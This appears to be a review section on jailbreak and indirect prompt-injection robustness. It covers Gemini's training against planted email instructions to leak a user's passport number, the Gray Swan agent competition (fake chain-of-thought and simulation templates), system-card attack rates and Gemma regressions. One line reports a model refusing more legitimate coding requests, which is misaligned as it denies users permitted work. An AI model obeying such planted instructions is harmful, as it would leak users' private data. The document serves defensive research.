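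Many comparisons of defences avoid part of this problem by fine-tuning the same pretrained model with different methods. But a ranking found on one pretrained model may not hold on another. The seed of the defence training can also matter more than it did here, as MixAT's uneven results on harmless requests showed.

The result also matters for developers who train a new model on attacks found against its predecessor. If the new model comes from a separate pretraining run, the old attacks may not expose some of its weaknesses, so developers have reason to search for attacks on the new model as well. The evidence comes from small models with ordinary safety training, and nobody has repeated the experiment with adversarially trained models of the size companies release.

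### Changes in the system prompt

A single model can also give very different results under different instructions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven open models in their default setting. They then resent the same jailbreaks after changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Five system prompts gave the model different personalities, such as conscientious or outgoing, and none mentioned safety.

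On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. On Llama-3.1-8B, one personality lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. At least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Picking the worst of five personality prompts exaggerates the typical effect, but a company would also want to know the worst case. No personality was safest overall, because each one's effect depended on both the model and the attack.

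Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any of these prompts, so testing refusals without jailbreaks would have missed the difference. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role descriptions that users had shared, in a setting where the default success rate was 14%. These changed the rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. System prompts like these are a natural distribution shift that any customer of a model can cause by accident. The models had ordinary safety training, and it would be useful to test whether adversarial training makes refusals steadier under such changes.

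### Are these problems getting harder to evaluate?

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness is harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers, and warn that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress. With an image classifier, gradient search finds attacks close to the strongest allowed, so accuracy under attack is a good indication of the model's real limits. With a language model, the attacks have no such bounds, people disagree about what counts as harmful, and human attackers often do better than programs. A low success rate may therefore only mean that nobody searched well enough. Companies also change their hosted models without announcing it, so researchers cannot repeat a test on the same system.

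The best reply, which Rando and colleagues discuss themselves, is that newer models are measurably harder to attack. Models can be compared in this way without a perfect definition of harm, as long as the judge's errors are similar for all of them. Xu and colleagues applied the same 13 attacks to ten models. The average success rate was 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) and 23% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). One attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero on o1-mini and 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

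The improvement is real but uneven. Attacks on Qwen3-235B, also from 2025, still succeeded 62% of the time on average, and disguising harmful requests as another task worked for 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rando and colleagues accept that models may have improved against typical attacks, but they see hardly any progress against the worst ones. Nasr and colleagues' results mostly support this view, though the 75% success rate of evolutionary search against GPT-5 Mini suggests a modest gain against adaptive attackers too.

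Evaluation is also easier for some threats than for others. In AgentDojo, a program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, so testers usually don't have to judge whether text is harmful. The check sometimes failed during Nasr and colleagues' competition, and human judges settled the disputed cases.

Rando and colleagues recommend that research meant to improve understanding focus on narrow, exactly defined problems. Small pixel changes were such a problem for images, and jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length would be another. Howe and colleagues' experiments on classifiers come close to this kind of problem, because the attacker could only insert a token string and every input had a correct label.

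## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies rarely rely on adversarial training alone. They may also filter a model's inputs and outputs, add safety instructions to its system prompt, restrict its tools and block users who keep attacking it. When an attack on the finished product fails, any of these protections could be the reason, rather than the training. Tests with some of them switched off therefore give better evidence about the training.

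### Training Gemini to ignore planted instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, now an old model. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The instruction tells Gemini to pass on the user's passport number, which appeared earlier in the conversation. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same injection has to work on many different conversations. The researchers attacked the models directly, without the guardrails used in Google's products.

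The three attacks used on Gemini were TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search. TAP and Actor-Critic use other models to write injections in ordinary language. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps the ones that make Gemini more likely to obey.

To build the training data, the researchers ran these attacks on conversations that involved many different tools. They then showed the successful injections to another model, which wrote thousands more. To get good answers, they added a warning after the untrusted text telling Gemini not to reveal private information, and kept the replies that did the user's task and ignored the injection. Fine-tuning on these replies taught Gemini to behave much the same way without the warning. They also used reinforcement learning.

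The training included the email tools but not the calendar tools. The table gives the success rate of each attack's best injection on new conversations, with the attacks run afresh against each model:

| Attack | Email (in training), Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar (held out), Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

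Against the calendar, the most effective of the three attack methods still worked almost every time, and an attacker would choose that one. The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points for both tools, which suggests that the protection carried over fully to the calendar, but most of the calendar's fall came from Beam Search. Beam Search's 0% success rate may partly reflect a failed search, because Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give an attack a poor signal to follow without making the model safer.

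Shi and colleagues point out that they used the same attack methods in training and testing. Their results therefore show how well the protection extends to a new tool, but don't show how well it extends to a new attack family.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. The researchers used 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were not in the training. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

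They also tried the warning as a protection in its own right. These are TAP's success rates against the calendar:

| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% | 6.2% |

Here the warning lowered the rate far more than the training did, and using both lowered it the most. The warning is not a complete solution, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information. Shi and colleagues also expect it to work less well against attacks that need several tool calls.

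They report no noticeable loss of ordinary ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the version they tested, matched other leading models on LMArena, a public leaderboard for chatbots. That makes a large loss unlikely, but it doesn't show how the same model would have scored without adversarial training.

### People against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in indirect prompt injection that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user.

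About 3% of attack attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

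Participants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The competition did not test attacks over several turns.

Claude and GPT models were the most robust. The open models were generally less robust, including a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained with SecAlign. The models differed in much more than their adversarial training, so this does not show that SecAlign fails to help. General ability explained little of the difference, and its correlation with the attack success rate (−0.31) could easily be due to chance.

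The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. Participants often reused a successful approach on other models, which may have inflated these transfer rates.

A robust model already resists most attacks collected from weaker models, so it can learn little from adversarial training on them. Its developer needs to train it on attacks found against that model or one at least as robust.

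Some attacks were general. One template that presented the task as a simulation worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The fake chain of thought was the most successful of 27 strategies, working in 4.3% of attempts. GPT-Red also found fake chain-of-thought attacks, which is further evidence that people and trained attackers discover some of the same weaknesses.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped design the scenarios and received the full data. It also sponsored an earlier competition in March and April 2025 and provided experts to rule on disputed results, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). These competitions are more independent than a company's own tests, but not fully independent, because the companies whose models took part also helped organise them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan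 repeated the injection competition several times up to August 2026, which should help keep the attacks current.

### Results in system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives prompt-injection results for several Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. A dash means the condition is unclear.

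| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Attacker adapts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong injections | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | – | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% | – | On |
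| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | – | 31% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | – | 0.5% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | – | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | Average per query | 0.21% | – | – |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time in the benchmark, about nine times the rate in the human competition. The benchmark used injections already known to be strong, whereas the competition counted every attempt, including those by beginners. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The actual rate was 63%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than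 others.

Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the kind of work it was doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the model withstood 200 attempts while coding but usually failed within 200 while operating a graphical interface.

Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model's own resistance. According to VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 system card, an adaptive attacker hijacked the browsing agent 31% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. With safeguards on and the model's reasoning turned off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports zero successes in 129 scenarios for the newer model. If the safeguards were on, this would be hardly any improvement on Opus 4.8, and we could infer little from it about how Anthropic trained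 Opus 5.

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it covers several models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these rates for an attacker with 15 attempts:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 did barely better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, even though it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and did much better in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, which may have left less to gain. Gray Swan's attacks may also differ from those GPT-Red tends to find. Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the outcome, so OpenAI's explanation would be useful. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge GPT-Red's effect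 only from tests that use GPT-Red.

### New attackers against GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests of the model without its production filters. The first uses fixed prompts that GPT-Red and other attackers wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half come from an attacker whose prompts were not in Astra's training. Astra refused most of them. OpenAI says the earlier models' low scores are expected because it chose prompts designed to break them, so the comparison with Astra is unfair to those models.

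The second test resembles a real attack more closely. The attackers converse with the model, adapt to its answers and get several attempts. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. OpenAI describes these attackers as held out and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models. This is some of the best evidence from a deployed model that robustness can transfer to new attackers, though OpenAI built the attackers and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

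Resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. This result is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, because the test uses GPT-Red's automated evaluations and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models and responds more safely to harmful ones.

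### Newer models can be easier to attack

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Mitra used an evolutionary search to look for the best jailbreak for each combination of tactic, text encoding and type of harm, and ran the search three times against each model. A jailbreak counted as successful if a judge model classified the reply as harmful.

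| Model | Release | Parameters | Success after search | Success of plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2024 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2 in every run, and it also answered more harmful requests that involved no attack. But with three runs per model, a difference this consistent would arise by chance 10% of the time, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The judge's labels are also in doubt, because a larger model gave the same label to only 34 of the 46 replies that the judge had labelled harmful.

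Gemma 3 was the first of the four to accept images, and Mitra suggests this change may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the most robust, so any such disruption is avoidable. The models also differ in size and training data, and the study does not isolate the effect of any of these differences.

Retesting Gemma 3 with old attacks would have hidden the decline. Attacks evolved against the other generations succeeded on it only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, while attacks from a new search succeeded 33.7% of the time.

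Models from companies that use adversarial training also sometimes do worse than their predecessors in some areas. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for resisting known injections through connected services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, and that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones and was slightly more vulnerable to prefilling attacks.

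### Separating adversarial training from other changes

A new release changes many things at once. For Astra, OpenAI lists alignment improvements ranging from pretraining data to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning. It also trained the model to be more cautious with users flagged as high-risk. The product around the model also affects its behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its chatbot site than through the API without a system prompt, because the site's system prompt includes safety instructions.

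Let R be an attack's success rate. The change between an old model without adversarial training and a new model with it is

$$R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new, trained}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new, untrained}})}_{\text{other changes}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{new, untrained}} - R_{\text{new, trained}})}_{\text{adversarial training}}$$

Developers usually publish only the overall change in attack success between an earlier model and its adversarially trained successor. In the Gemini study, for example, the Actor-Critic attack's success rate against the email tool fell by 25.4 percentage points, from 66.2% for the earlier model to 40.8% for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language. Adversarial training lowered the rate by 39.2 points if the attack would have succeeded 80% of the time against an untrained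 Gemini 2.5, but by only 9.2 points if it would have succeeded 50% of the time.

The range is much narrower for TAP and the calendar. Even if Gemini 2.5 would have failed every time without adversarial training, the training lowered its failure rate by at most 5.4 points.

Comparing versions of GPT-5.6 trained with and without attacks would measure the effect of adversarial training directly, but that comparison is missing. Both versions should start from the same model and get the same tasks and amount of training. Otherwise, extra practice with tools could look like a benefit of adversarial training. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

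The developer should then attack each version separately, using people and automated attackers that played no part in the training. It should report the attack success rate for several numbers of attempts, with filters on and off, and the share of legitimate tasks that each version completes. Low success rates require large tests, since reliably distinguishing 0.2% from 0.5% takes about 6,000 independent attempts on each version.

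Training a second, less protected version for comparison would be expensive for the largest models, but a developer could repeat only the last stage of training. Wallace and colleagues have already compared different training attackers on a small model, so the approach is practical at that scale. The developer would not have to release the less protected version. It could let the UK AI Security Institute or Gray Swan test both versions and publish the difference.
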